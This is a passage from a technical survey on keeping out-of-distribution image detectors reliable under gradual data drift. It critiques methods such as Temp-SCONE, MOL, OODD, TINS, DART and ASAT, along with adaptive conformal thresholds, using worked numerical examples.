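Naiknaware and colleagues also ran SCONE and Temp-SCONE on four image collections with no continuity between them: CIFAR-10, Imagenette, CINIC-10 and STL-10. They report that the two methods' curves overlap, and conclude that the penalty needs gradual drift to help. The appendix results for these runs are less clear-cut. The table shows the FPR95 of the convolutional network with house numbers as the unknown images.

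| Altered images | Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | CINIC-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | SCONE | 56.1% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Noise | Temp-SCONE, ATC | 64.9% | 95.8% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Noise | Temp-SCONE, AC | 63.0% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Blur | SCONE | 65.0% | 96.1% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Blur | Temp-SCONE, ATC | 65.3% | 96.0% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| Blur | Temp-SCONE, AC | 50.0% | 92.8% | 80.7% | 75.1% |

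On STL-10, Temp-SCONE ranges from nine points worse than SCONE to eleven points better. Most of these gaps already exist on CIFAR-10, the first collection, where the pseudocode sets the penalty to zero. If the code does the same, the 15-point gap there between SCONE and the AC version is due to chance. The appendix doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so a modest gap between two curves on CLEAR or Yearbook could also be due to chance.

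The transformer's results can't show whether continuity matters. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 83.16% in all 24 runs, regardless of the method, the alteration or the unknown images, so the training being compared seems to have barely changed the network. The convolutional network did change, but it classified only about 5% of Imagenette pictures correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It had evidently not learned Imagenette's classes. These include a fish, a church and a golf ball, which are not in CIFAR-10.

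The lack of gain is therefore only weak evidence that the penalty needs continuity, because the classes changed along with the style and the classifier failed. A better control would be to run CLEAR with its ten periods in random order, which would remove the continuity but keep the same pictures and classes. If the penalty works by exploiting gradual change, its advantage should shrink.

### The theorem behind Temp-SCONE and T-QPM

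Both papers present the same theorem as support for temporal consistency. It concerns GErr_t, the classification loss (cross-entropy) on altered images of known classes in period t:

GErr_{t+1} − GErr_t ≥ −κΔ − κΞ − ρ²F + C + Conf_t − Conf_{t+1}

Δ measures how far altered known images are from unknown ones, and Ξ grows with the detector's training loss on unknown images. F is the Fisher information, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the model's parameters change slightly. Conf_t is the model's confidence in period t, C is a constant, and κ and ρ² are positive factors.

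The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. Within a period, the true label probabilities are always equally far from uniform.
2. The predicted and true probabilities belong to the same family of distributions, and their parameters differ by a bounded amount.
3. For some constant Z, the entropy H of the true labels satisfies H_{t+1} − H_t ≥ Z + Conf_t − Conf_{t+1}.

The second assumption takes for granted that the model stays reasonably close to the truth, which is the very thing in doubt under drift.

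The proof subtracts an upper bound on the loss in the old period from a lower bound on the loss in the new period. Qingyang Zhang and colleagues published the lower bound in 2024. The result contains the change in the entropy of the true labels, and the proof then uses the third assumption to replace this with the change in confidence.

Confidence enters the theorem only at this last step, and the assumption behind it is very weak because Z can take any value. With ten classes, entropy can fall by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and confidence by at most 0.9, so the inequality always holds for Z = −3.3. It would also hold for Z = −3.4 if confidence were replaced by the average brightness of the images on a scale from 0 to 1. But Z is part of C, and a Z this low makes the bound useless, since guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

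Naiknaware and colleagues motivate the assumption with a lemma that the largest probability can't rise when entropy rises. Their proof assumes the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, and the lemma is false without this condition. For example, if the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.95 and the largest probability rises too. The lemma also concerns the true label probabilities, while the theorem defines Conf from the model's output. A clear photograph of a camera has one correct label, so the entropy of its true label probabilities is near zero in every period, however confident the model is.

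A stronger third assumption would not fix the argument, because the theorem bounds the change in loss only from below. A bound of −0.1, for example, allows the loss to stay the same or rise by 2. Stable confidence makes the last two terms cancel, while rising confidence makes their sum negative and lowers the bound further. A low bound therefore does not indicate a good model, since a model can lower it by growing ever more overconfident. The theorem provides neither the upper bound on the change in loss needed for a guarantee for Temp-SCONE nor the bound on missed OOD images needed to guarantee better detection.

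### Robust detectors and hidden decline

Stable confidence can be a sign of real robustness. Suppose the network recognises cameras by parts that old and new designs share, such as the glass of the lens. Average confidence stays at 0.90, the error rises only from 10% to 11%, and okapis still score low. The penalty worked as intended if it led the network to rely on those shared parts.

But a detector can keep its confidence stable much more easily by scaling up all its logits. The earlier mirrorless camera had a logit of 5 for "camera" and 2 for each of the other nine classes, which gave a confidence of only 0.69. Doubling all the logits restores the 0.98 of older cameras without changing any predicted label. It also raises the confidence for an okapi, whose highest logit is 4 with nine others at 2, from 0.45 to 0.86. A detector that uses confidence as its score, with a threshold of 0.8,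 would reject both pictures before the doubling and accept both afterwards, so it would correctly accept the camera but fail to detect the okapi as unknown. If the camera's highest logit had been for "computer", the doubling would have raised the classifier's confidence in that wrong answer to 0.98.

The penalty on rising confidence doesn't prevent this. It applies only to altered images, and if the detector's confidence on those images has also dropped, doubling that confidence may only return it to its earlier level.

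Labels from the current period help. When the top logit belongs to the wrong class, doubling the logits raises the classification loss on that picture from 3.4 to 6.0, so training discourages it. Temp-SCONE has such labels, but a detector without them lacks this protection. *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) observes that self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, often falls short under distribution shift because the gap between confidence and accuracy widens.

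The penalty can also stop ATC from working as a warning. An operator without labels could watch ATC and investigate if it rose from 10% to 18%. Once training holds ATC at 10%, it may stay there even if the true error reaches 18%. A small labelled sample kept out of training avoids this problem. With 200 recent pictures of known objects, an 18% error rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 10%. Checking for missed unknown objects takes a separate sample of them, because a classifier can stay accurate on known objects such as cameras while its detector starts to accept unknown ones such as okapis.

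## Can a detector update itself from the images it meets in use?

A detector can update itself in use, but new images alone don't show whether an unfamiliar kind of picture is a changed known class or an unknown one. A person can supply that information by labelling recent images, as T-QPM requires, or just by removing the unknown objects from them. Without such help, a method has to assume something about how known and unknown images differ. Such methods work well when the unknown objects change and the known classes stay the same. Where tests also change the known classes, they use artificial noise, blur and weather rather than the new designs that appear over years.

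### Adapting from a hundred known objects

An early attempt came from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*. Their detector starts with many labelled ID images. In each later period it receives a small set of current ID images and has to adjust to them. The problem statement requires both distributions to move in small steps:

d(ID_i, ID_{i+1}) < ε and d(OOD_i, OOD_{i+1}) < ε

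Here d is a distance between distributions and ε is a small number. The steps can still add up to a large change.

The small sets have no class labels, but they contain only known objects, so somebody must have removed the unknown ones, such as okapis. Separating known from unknown objects is the detector's job. Doing it by hand takes less work than labelling the class of every object, but the updating still relies on supervision.

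The method, MOL, splits the network into a feature extractor, a small adapter and a classifier. Training rehearses the updates that the detector will have to make later:

1. Give the adapter and classifier random values, and pick a sequence of ten altered sets from the training data.
2. For each set in turn, adjust the adapter and classifier. They should still classify the original labelled images, produce similar outputs for original and altered images, and give altered ID images higher energy scores than artificial outliers.
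3. Adjust the feature extractor so that these updates work better, and so that neighbouring sets produce similar outputs.
4. Repeat with another sequence.

MOL has no real OOD images to train on, so its artificial outliers are random points from the sparse edges of the class clusters. During use, the feature extractor stays frozen and only step 2 continues, with 100 images per period.

Making the outputs for old and new images similar can cause errors when the mix of classes changes. If cameras rise from a tenth of the pictures to half, the outputs should differ, and forcing them to match would push the predictions for some cameras towards other classes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls a change in the class mix *label shift* and notes that it often occurs together with covariate shift.

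Wu and colleagues tested MOL on corrupted photographs, with the severity of the corruption rising and falling in steps. The unknown images had the same corruptions. The table compares MOL with LogitNorm, a training method that reduces overconfidence, with and without a simple classifier update on the same 100 images.

| Known images | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm, no update | 43.5% | 0.591 | 93.6% |
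| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm, simple update | 59.1% | 0.664 | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MOL | 64.1% | 0.706 | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm, no update | 23.4% | 0.559 | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm, simple update | 38.5% | 0.607 | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | MOL | 57.4% | 0.663 | 88.9% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from updating itself, and MOL's rehearsal of the updates added less. On CIFAR-100, rehearsal accounted for more than half of the gain. Even so, MOL missed over 85% of the unknown images at 95% coverage on both datasets.

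MOL's results on rotated handwritten digits look much better, with an AUROC of 0.977 and an FPR95 of 11.5%. But Gram, a detector that never updated, had an AUROC of 0.975 and a lower FPR95 of 7.6%. MOL had a clearer advantage in accuracy, at 35.6% against 25.6%. Both accuracy figures are low, perhaps partly because a 6 turned by 174 degrees is almost a 9. The test also begins with a jump from training rotations of up to 60 degrees to a first test set at 120 degrees, so only the later steps, of 6 degrees each, are small.

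### Learning what the current unknown objects look like

OODD does without the sorted images. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, keep two dictionaries of image features. The ID dictionary comes from the training images and never changes. The OOD dictionary is a queue of fixed length that holds the test images least similar to the ID dictionary so far. The score of a new image x is

S(x) = (similarity to the ID dictionary) − (similarity to the OOD dictionary)

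Each term uses the cosine similarity to a close entry, such as the fifth closest, so that one odd entry has little effect. For example, an okapi with a similarity of 0.50 to the ID dictionary and 0.40 to the OOD dictionary would score 0.10. After five okapis have entered the queue, the next okapi's similarity to the OOD dictionary might be 0.95, which would give it a score of −0.45.

Yang and colleagues tested what they call temporal drift by using CIFAR-100 as the known classes and presenting three OOD collections (textures, scenes and house numbers) one after another. The queue reduced the mean FPR95 from 55.3% to between 35.9% and 37.9%, depending on the order of the collections.

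The order affected individual collections more than these means suggest. OODD missed 35.3% of the textures when they came first, 42.4% when they came second and 45.4% when they came last. A likely reason is that queue entries don't expire, and a new image gets in only if it is less like the ID dictionary than the queue's most ID-like entry. Extreme images from an earlier collection can therefore keep out images from later collections.

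TINS, a 2026 method from a group with the same first author, works with CLIP and addresses this problem. It starts from 2,000 *negative labels*, words that fit the known classes poorly, and computes

S(x) = K(x) / (K(x) + N(x))

where K(x) adds up the image's match with the known class phrases and N(x) its match with the negative labels. As Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *TINS*, an image with a score below 0.3 prompts the method to invent a new negative label. It adjusts an artificial word until "a photo of" that word matches the image, while keeping the word away from the average image of every known class. A bank holds up to 2,000 such words. Words that no longer fit go into a buffer, and whenever the buffer fills up, TINS mixes the better half of it back into the bank at random. Older and newer unknown objects both stay represented as a result.

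The temporal test used ImageNet-1k as the known classes and four OOD collections in four orders. Mean FPR95 was 9.6% with the buffer, 14.1% without it, and 25.4% for a detector with only fixed negative labels. The buffer reduced the influence of earlier images but did not remove it. With the buffer, TINS missed 10.1% of textures when they came first and 22.8% when they came last, compared with 37.2% when they came last without the buffer.

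In both temporal tests, the known images came from the same collection throughout, so neither test included cameras whose look changed. The safeguards might even make a detector more likely to reject new cameras. Suppose a mirrorless camera has a similarity of 0.70 to OODD's ID dictionary and 0.40 to its OOD dictionary. Its score is the difference, 0.30, so a threshold of 0.20 accepts it as known. But the queue always holds the least familiar images seen so far, whether or not any of them is unknown. In a stream with few okapis, five mirrorless cameras may well enter the queue, and the next one then scores about −0.25, below the threshold. TINS keeps its invented words away from the old cameras, but this doesn't protect a new camera that looks different.

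Yang and colleagues also tested TINS with sketches as the known images, and it missed only 2.0% of the unknown ones. But they gave it four labeled sketches of each class to build new class averages, and the unknown images were still photographs, which are easy to tell from sketches.

### Why unlabelled images can't settle the question

Suppose a single number summarises each picture, and labelled cameras from year 0 have values close to 0. In year 10, half of the unlabelled pictures have values close to 0 and the other half have values close to 6. All of the pictures could show cameras, half of them with a new design, or cameras could look the same as before and half of the pictures could show an unknown gadget.

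Both explanations predict the same values in the same proportions, so more unlabelled pictures would not help, however many there were. If the detector accepts the second group, it makes no errors under the first explanation but misses every gadget under the second. If it rejects the group, it catches every gadget under the second explanation but wrongly rejects half of all cameras under the first. One correct label from the second group would show which explanation is right.

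Given some assumptions, a detector can also use images from the years in between to separate known from unknown images. Suppose that known images always lie within distance r of their centre, that the centre moves by at most ε per period, and that unknown images stay more than r + 2ε away from it. The detector accepts everything within r + ε of last period's centre. By the triangle inequality, this includes every known image and excludes every unknown one. The detector can then compute the new centre from the accepted images and repeat the process for the next period.

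With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, the detector accepts images within 1.5 of the last centre, and the cameras can move from 0 to 6 over twelve periods without causing an error. If they made the same move in one period, the detector would reject them all. Moving in small steps is the basic idea of *gradual domain adaptation*, which adapts a model to a distant distribution through a chain of nearby ones. If no pictures arrive for four periods, the centre may have moved by 2, so the detector has to accept everything within 3 of the last centre, and it avoids errors only if unknown objects stay more than 5 from the centre's new position.

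Small steps between distributions are not enough, however. If the new design at 6 gains five percentage points of all cameras every year until it reaches half, the distribution of camera pictures changes by only 5% a year, measured by the share of probability that moves, yet no camera ever has a value of 3. A gadget that slowly becomes more common would produce exactly the same pictures. The definition used by Wu and colleagues does not specify a distance, and both cases satisfy it under many common ones. The argument works only under the stricter condition that every new design closely resembles an earlier one. That condition may hold when designs change a little each year and fail when a new type of camera spreads alongside the old one.

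### Letting both references move

DART relies on other assumptions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, assume that a change such as snow affects known and unknown images alike, and that the unknown images met within a short time resemble one another. DART keeps one average for all known images and another for all unknown ones, at several layers of the network, and scores an image by its relative distance to the two:

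S(x) = 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_unknown)

The detector divides the first batch of images into two groups by the classifier's confidence (MSP). It divides each later batch by S(x), computes the average of each group, and moves the two stored averages towards these new ones. It uses no labels and leaves the network unchanged.

This test is more relevant than those of OODD and TINS because Lee and colleagues corrupted the known images as well as the unknown ones, using 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The table shows averages over all corruptions.

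| Known images | Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, corrupted | Nearest neighbours, no update | 0.378 | 95.6% |
| ImageNet-1k, corrupted | OODD | 0.737 | 67.6% |
| ImageNet-1k, corrupted | DART | 0.891 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Nearest neighbours, no update | 0.654 | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | OODD | 0.836 | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | DART | 0.777 | 52.7% |

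On ImageNet-1k, moving both references worked far better than moving only the OOD one. On CIFAR-100, the two methods missed about the same number of unknown images, but OODD ranked the images better overall.

DART's assumptions suit fog, which affects every picture, better than a redesign of cameras. DART keeps one average for all known classes, so images of the new cameras may lie closer to the unknown average than to the known one, and the next update would then move the unknown average towards them. DART also assumes that unknown images resemble one another, but this has limits, as its AUROC fell to 0.681 when five different OOD collections arrived mixed together. Lee and colleagues report that DART kept performing well when the type of corruption changed partway through a stream, though this tested recovery from sudden changes and not years of slow drift.

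### How errors build on themselves

All of these methods treat some of their own guesses as labels, and with altered images those guesses are often wrong. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed corrupted known images with corrupted unknown ones and used the true answers to find the threshold that best separated the two. Even this threshold sorted only 61% to 76% of the images correctly, depending on the collection.

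How much harm the wrong guesses do depends on how common unknown objects are. Take a detector that accepts 95% of known images and flags 70% of unknown ones:

| Share of unknown images in the stream | Unknown images among those accepted | Known images among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 88% |
| 50% | 24% | 7% |

If unknown objects are rare, the accepted images are a fairly clean source for updating the ID reference, but a detector that learns "unknown" from its flagged images learns mostly from known ones. If half the stream is unknown, the flagged images are a cleaner source, but more unknown images are wrongly accepted. DART's main tests used equal numbers of known and unknown images, which makes it easier to build a reference for unknown objects than it would be in most real streams. For TINS, FPR95 on one OOD collection was 2.5% with equal numbers and 12.2% with fifty known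 images for each unknown one.

A wrong guess then makes similar errors more likely. Suppose a detector stores every image it accepts and scores new images by their closest match. If it accepts a gadget that looks a little like a camera, it can then accept another that looks slightly less like a camera but matches the first gadget, and so on. Sekeh and Wisell's result on growing pools implies that the detector can't recover unless its threshold changes.

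Updating a reference can also move it to the wrong place. In DART, bad initial guesses can reverse the averages for known and unknown images, so that each sits among the other's images. Later batches then reinforce the mistake, because DART assigns each image to the nearer average. Lee and colleagues found that this reversal ruined detection with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and one type of noise. To correct it, they compare the averages every few batches with a group of images that the classifier labels confidently, and swap the averages if they are clearly reversed. This works only while the classifier's confidence still roughly indicates which objects are known.

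Updating the network itself carries a further risk. Many methods of *test-time adaptation*, which adjust a classifier to unlabelled images in use, train it to be more confident about those images. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that this can make the classifier overconfident that unknown objects belong to known classes, and that the resulting updates do harm. Zhao and colleagues measured part of this effect. The feature vectors of all inputs grew longer during adaptation, which raises confidence much as doubling every logit would.

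Their own method, ROSETTA, instead turns the features of presumed ID images towards a running average for their class and shrinks the features of presumed OOD images. They report better classification and detection than earlier methods on corrupted images. But ROSETTA still relies on the detector's guesses, so if a new camera fell on the wrong side of the threshold, ROSETTA would shrink its features.

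Besides contamination, updating can fail because the number of negative labels keeps growing. With all its safeguards removed, TINS had an FPR95 of 44.3%, worse than the 25.4% of the detector with fixed negative labels, and most of the damage came from this growth. Each added label increases N(x), so a camera seen late scores lower than the same camera seen at the start, and no single threshold suits both. Averaging the scores over groups of negative labels, with the labels in random order, brought FPR95 down to 9.9%. Adding the safeguard against contamination, which keeps the invented words away from known classes, reduced it to 6.7%.

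### Collapse and resetting

In the extreme case, a classifier that trains itself to be confident can *collapse*, giving every picture the same label with full confidence, which satisfies the training objective perfectly. A common countermeasure, which ROSETTA also uses, is a term that rewards variety in the predictions across a batch. This term prevents total collapse, but on a day when nearly all the pictures show cameras, it wrongly favors predicting other classes.

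A simpler precaution is to return to a saved version at regular intervals, which erases accumulated errors. For passing changes such as weather, little is lost because the detector can adapt again from the same starting point. Under long drift, however, the original version can become too outdated to adapt again. In the earlier example with r = 1 and ε = 0.5, the centre can move by 5 in ten periods. A detector reset to year 0 would then accept only images within 1.5 of the old centre, while every current camera would lie at least 4 away from it, so the detector could not resume updating. It is safer to return to the most recent version that performed well on a small labelled sample, though someone has to keep supplying such samples.

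The published sequences are too short to show how often a reset is necessary. MOL's test sequences have ten steps, while the temporal test of OODD runs through three OOD collections and that of TINS through four. MOL is partly protected against slow decline because every update also trains on the original labelled images. Under long drift this has a drawback, since it continually trains the network to treat old and new cameras alike.

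### When somebody wants the reference to move

If members of the public can upload images to a self-updating detector, someone could try to shift its reference gradually until it accepts a kind of object it should flag, or flags one it should accept. The detector may be unable to distinguish this from drift, because the two-cluster problem arises whether or not the change is deliberate. The main experiments with MOL, OODD, TINS and DART include no images meant to manipulate the detector, so they don't measure this risk.

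A simple calculation shows which limits help. Take the detector that accepts images within R = 1.5 of its centre, and suppose that honest pictures of cameras are not changing and lie evenly within 1 of their true centre. Each update moves the stored centre part of the way towards the average of the accepted images. If a share s of those images is hostile, the stored centre can end up at most

s · R / (1 − s)

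from the true one, as long as it still accepts all the honest pictures. With s = 10%, the limit is about 0.17. At s = 25% it reaches 0.5, and beyond that the detector may begin to reject honest pictures, which increases the hostile share among the rest and removes the bound.

Smaller updates don't change this limit, but the centre takes longer to reach it, which is useful if someone checks the detector in the meantime. Capping the number of images from one source in each update reduces s directly. A narrower acceptance region also lowers the limit, but the detector needs the margin between 1 and 1.5 to follow real drift. If drift from the cameras is 0.5 per period, it already uses the whole margin, and even a small hostile share can then cause the detector to reject legitimate images.

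Another check is to run a frozen copy of the detector alongside the one being updated. When the two begin to disagree about many images, the operator can suspend updates and have people label some of the disputed ones. The operator can't tell from the disagreement alone whether a new fashion or an attack caused it, but can see which images would be most useful to label.

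## Can the threshold be moved safely as scores drift?

Moving the threshold is the simplest remedy for drift because it leaves the network, the prototypes and the score unchanged. It can hold one of the two error rates near a target as long as someone keeps labelling recent images. Labels for known objects let an operator control false rejection, and labels for unknown objects let them control missed OOD. The two main methods that use human feedback control only missed OOD, so their guarantee can still hold while they reject more and more new cameras.

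### What 500 labelled images can show

Suppose an operator has set the threshold to reject 5% of known objects and now collects 500 recent images of known objects. If nothing has changed, about 25 will score below the threshold. The measured rejection rate has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about one percentage point. A rise to 12.6%, as in the earlier invented example, would mean about 63 rejections, far more than chance would produce. A rise to 6% would mean 30, which could easily be chance. Detecting a rise to 6% four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 3,100 images.

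A single class is harder to check. If 50 of the 500 images show cameras, the standard error for cameras is three percentage points. The operator would notice if the detector rejected 44% of them, but not if it rejected 8%.

To reset the threshold, the operator sorts the 500 scores and uses the 25th lowest. This rejects 5% of known objects on average, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 7%, depending on which images were sampled. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a lower threshold that keeps the rate at or below the target with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence with 500 images, this is the 17th-lowest score, which rejects only 3.4% of known objects on average but misses more unknown ones.

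Resetting the threshold corrects an outdated setting, but it doesn't restore lost separation between the scores of known and unknown objects. The 500 images of known objects also can't be used to measure how many more unknown objects the detector misses at the new threshold.

### Reviewing flagged images and a few accepted ones

In medical diagnosis, missing an unknown disease can be much worse than sending an ordinary scan to a doctor. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, therefore keep missed OOD below a target α, such as 5%, and accept as many known objects as that allows. Their method works with any score:

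1. The threshold starts at infinity, so people label every image.
2. Once the threshold has come down, people label every flagged image and a random share p of the accepted ones (20% in the experiments).
3. For each candidate threshold, the method estimates what share of unknown objects it would accept. An unknown object found among the flagged images counts once. One found among the accepted images counts 1/p times, here five, to make up for the accepted images that nobody checked.
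4. The method adds a safety margin ψ to each estimate and picks the lowest threshold at which the total is at most α.

Suppose 100 unknown objects arrive, the detector flags 90 of them, and people check two of the ten it accepted. Each checked object stands for five accepted ones, so the two count as ten, and the estimated share of unknown objects accepted is 10/(90 + 10) = 10%. The 2024 formula, read literally, divides by the 92 confirmed unknown objects and gives 10.9%, a higher and therefore more cautious estimate.

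The margin is

ψ = √( (3c/N) · [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)] ), with c = 1 − b + b/p²

N is the number of confirmed unknown objects, b the share of them found by random checks, L the number of candidate thresholds, and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The margin holds for all thresholds and all times at once, so the method can update the threshold after every image. If the distributions don't change, the share of unknown objects it misses stays at or below α after a short start-up phase, with probability at least 1 − δ.

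The experiments used a smaller margin, with constants that Vishwakarma and colleagues chose by simulating coin tosses. The difference is large. With α = 5%, δ = 20% and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the proven margin falls to 5% only after about 16,600 unknown objects. With the simulated constants, about 350 were enough, as the results on synthetic scores show:

| Share of unknown objects | Images before the detector accepts any | Unknown objects among them | Images until missed OOD is within one point of the target |
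|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |

The second and last columns are averages over ten runs, and the last varied widely between runs. When unknown objects are rare, people have to label thousands of ordinary pictures before the detector saves them any work.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested what happens when the unknown objects change. After 50,000 images they replaced one mixture of OOD collections with another, and the old examples distorted the estimate. Using only the most recent confirmed unknown objects helped the threshold adapt sooner. But a small window keeps the margin wide, so the detector rejects more known objects than necessary. The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the unknown objects, and missed OOD can exceed the target until the threshold catches up.

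### Updating the score as well

A threshold can't improve a score that ranks known and unknown objects badly. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, use the same human labels to train a new score from time to time. The score comes from a small two-layer network that takes the classifier's features as input. Training minimises

−(coverage) + 1.5 · (missed OOD)

with smooth curves in place of yes-or-no counts, so that gradient descent works. In the experiments with a fixed OOD distribution, the network retrained after every 100 new unknown objects at first and after every 1,000 later on. ASAT adopts a new score only if it clearly raises coverage on a stored set of ID images, and it then sets the threshold much as the 2024 method does.

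In the main tests, the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and a fifth of the images were unknown. When the distributions did not change, both ASAT and the older method kept missed OOD below 5%. ASAT accepted nothing for longer at the start because its margin is wider, but it later accepted more known objects. Yamada and colleagues report that coverage improved by over 40% when ASAT started from the energy score. When the unknown objects changed from CIFAR-100 pictures to scenes or the reverse, missed OOD could exceed the target for a while, and ASAT's initial violations were larger than the older method's because its score had specialised in the earlier unknown objects.

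The formal guarantee covers a different version of ASAT from the one in the experiments. In the proof, the method sets each threshold using only images that arrived after the current score was trained. In the experiments, it reused the training images to set the threshold, and again used a smaller margin with tuned constants. The results are evidence that this version works on these collections, but they don't test the guarantee.

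### Why the guarantee doesn't protect new cameras

Whether an unknown object is missed depends only on its score and the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that a change in the ID images therefore does not change their optimal threshold. This is an advantage for their purpose, but under temporal drift the method does not adjust to falling ID scores.

Their synthetic scores make it possible to calculate the effect. Unknown objects have a mean score of −6 and known objects a mean of 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 4, and a fifth of the images show unknown objects. A threshold of 0.58 misses exactly 5% of the unknown objects. The table shows what happens if drift lowers only the mean score of the known objects.

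| Mean score of known objects | Missed OOD | False rejection | Share of all images that people label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5% | 10.9% | 42% |
| 3.5 | 5% | 23.3% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 40.9% | 61% |

The promised limit on missed out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs holds in every row of the table, but false rejection nearly quadruples. People correct each wrong rejection, so these errors create extra work. An operator who monitors only missed OOD inputs would not see the increase in false rejection.

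ASAT is also weak under drift because it measures coverage on ID images collected before deployment. Its estimate for a given score and threshold therefore never changes, however different the new cameras look. Training also uses only those old images as examples of known objects, so a new score could separate old cameras from current unknown objects very well and still reject a mirrorless camera. Yamada and colleagues state that their guarantees assume a stationary OOD distribution, and they list covariate shift as an open problem.

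The existing labels are enough to detect the drift. When people review a flagged camera, they record that it is a known object, but neither method uses that label to set the threshold. In the middle row of the table, 233 of every 1,000 known objects are flagged and 767 are accepted. Random checks would cover about 153 of the accepted objects, and weighting these by five gives an estimated false rejection rate of 233/(233 + 765), or 23.3%. An operator could track this rate without extra labelling and retrain the score on the newly labelled cameras when the rate rises. Lowering the threshold instead would break the guarantee about missed OOD objects.

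### Correcting the threshold after each mistake

A different line of work controls the error caused by drift in known classes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) develops a method for predictions that are ranges or sets of answers, which should contain the true answer a given share of the time. The method widens the sets after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success.

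For a detector, the miss is a false rejection. The operator keeps a stored list of ID scores and a working level α_t, and rejects images that score below the α_t quantile of the list. After each labelled image of a known object, the level changes to

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where α is the target rate, err_t is 1 if the detector rejected the image and 0 if it accepted it, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each false rejection lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and each acceptance raises it by 0.025. One rejection therefore balances nineteen acceptances.

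For any sequence of images, including one designed to cause trouble, the average error over T labelled images satisfies

| average of err_t − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

provided the detector accepts everything when the level falls below 0 and rejects everything when it rises above 1. With a starting level of 5%, the right-hand side is 191/T. After 500 labels the bound is 38 percentage points, which is useless in practice, and getting it down to one point takes 19,100 labels.

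Typical behaviour is much better than this worst case. To correct the earlier rise in false rejection from 5% to 12.6%, the working level has to drop from 5% to 1.6%. With γ = 0.005, the working level makes about 90% of that drop in 200 labels on average. The false rejection rate then fluctuates around 5%, with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points. A smaller step would reduce the fluctuation but slow the adjustment.

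Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of share prices, where the true answer is known the next day. A photograph's true class is known only if someone labels it. For cases where only some labels arrive, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) divide each step by the probability that the label would arrive, in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. They designed this for robots that learn from human corrections, but it suits a detector whose operator labels every flagged image and a fifth of the accepted ones. Each labelled accepted image then counts five times. Without this weighting, the false rejection rate would settle near 1% instead of 5%, and the detector would miss more unknown objects than intended.

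The guarantee with missing labels holds only in expectation, according to *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025). This is unavoidable because the threshold can't move during an unlucky run of unlabeled images. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reduces the labeling work by requesting labels for a share of images proportional to T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of images. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 labels for 1,000 images and 10,000 for a million.

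Even with all the labels, the rule controls only a long-run average. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that it gives no guarantee for any single step. A detector could reject few cameras for years and many just after a redesign, and still have the right average. The average may also hide a badly affected class, and *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) found that the rule can fail to control errors among a selected subset of cases. Giving each class its own threshold would help, but each class would then need its own supply of labels.

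The rule also doesn't limit missed OOD images, which can become more common every year as the threshold falls to preserve coverage. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows how well such a correction can hide a problem, using a language model that answers ten-option questions. After a harmful shift, a fixed threshold excluded the right answer 48.6% of the time. A self-correcting threshold excluded it 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target, but only by keeping nearly nine of the ten options on average. Its error rate gave no sign of the shift. Operators of image detectors should therefore record how the threshold changes and check some accepted images for unknown objects.

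### Resetting the threshold without labels

Some recent anomaly detection methods also try to control false alarms under drift. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) does this for sensor signals by learning how much weight to give each earlier score when setting the threshold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) resets an OOD threshold from an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown images.

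If the operator can state the largest share π of unknown objects to expect, the detector flags only the lowest-scoring fraction α(1 − π) of recent images. With α = 5% and π = 10%, that is 4.5% of the stream. Even if every flagged image showed a known object, the false rejection rate would be 4.5/90 = 5%. However, if unknown objects do make up 10% of the stream, the detector can catch at most 45% of them.

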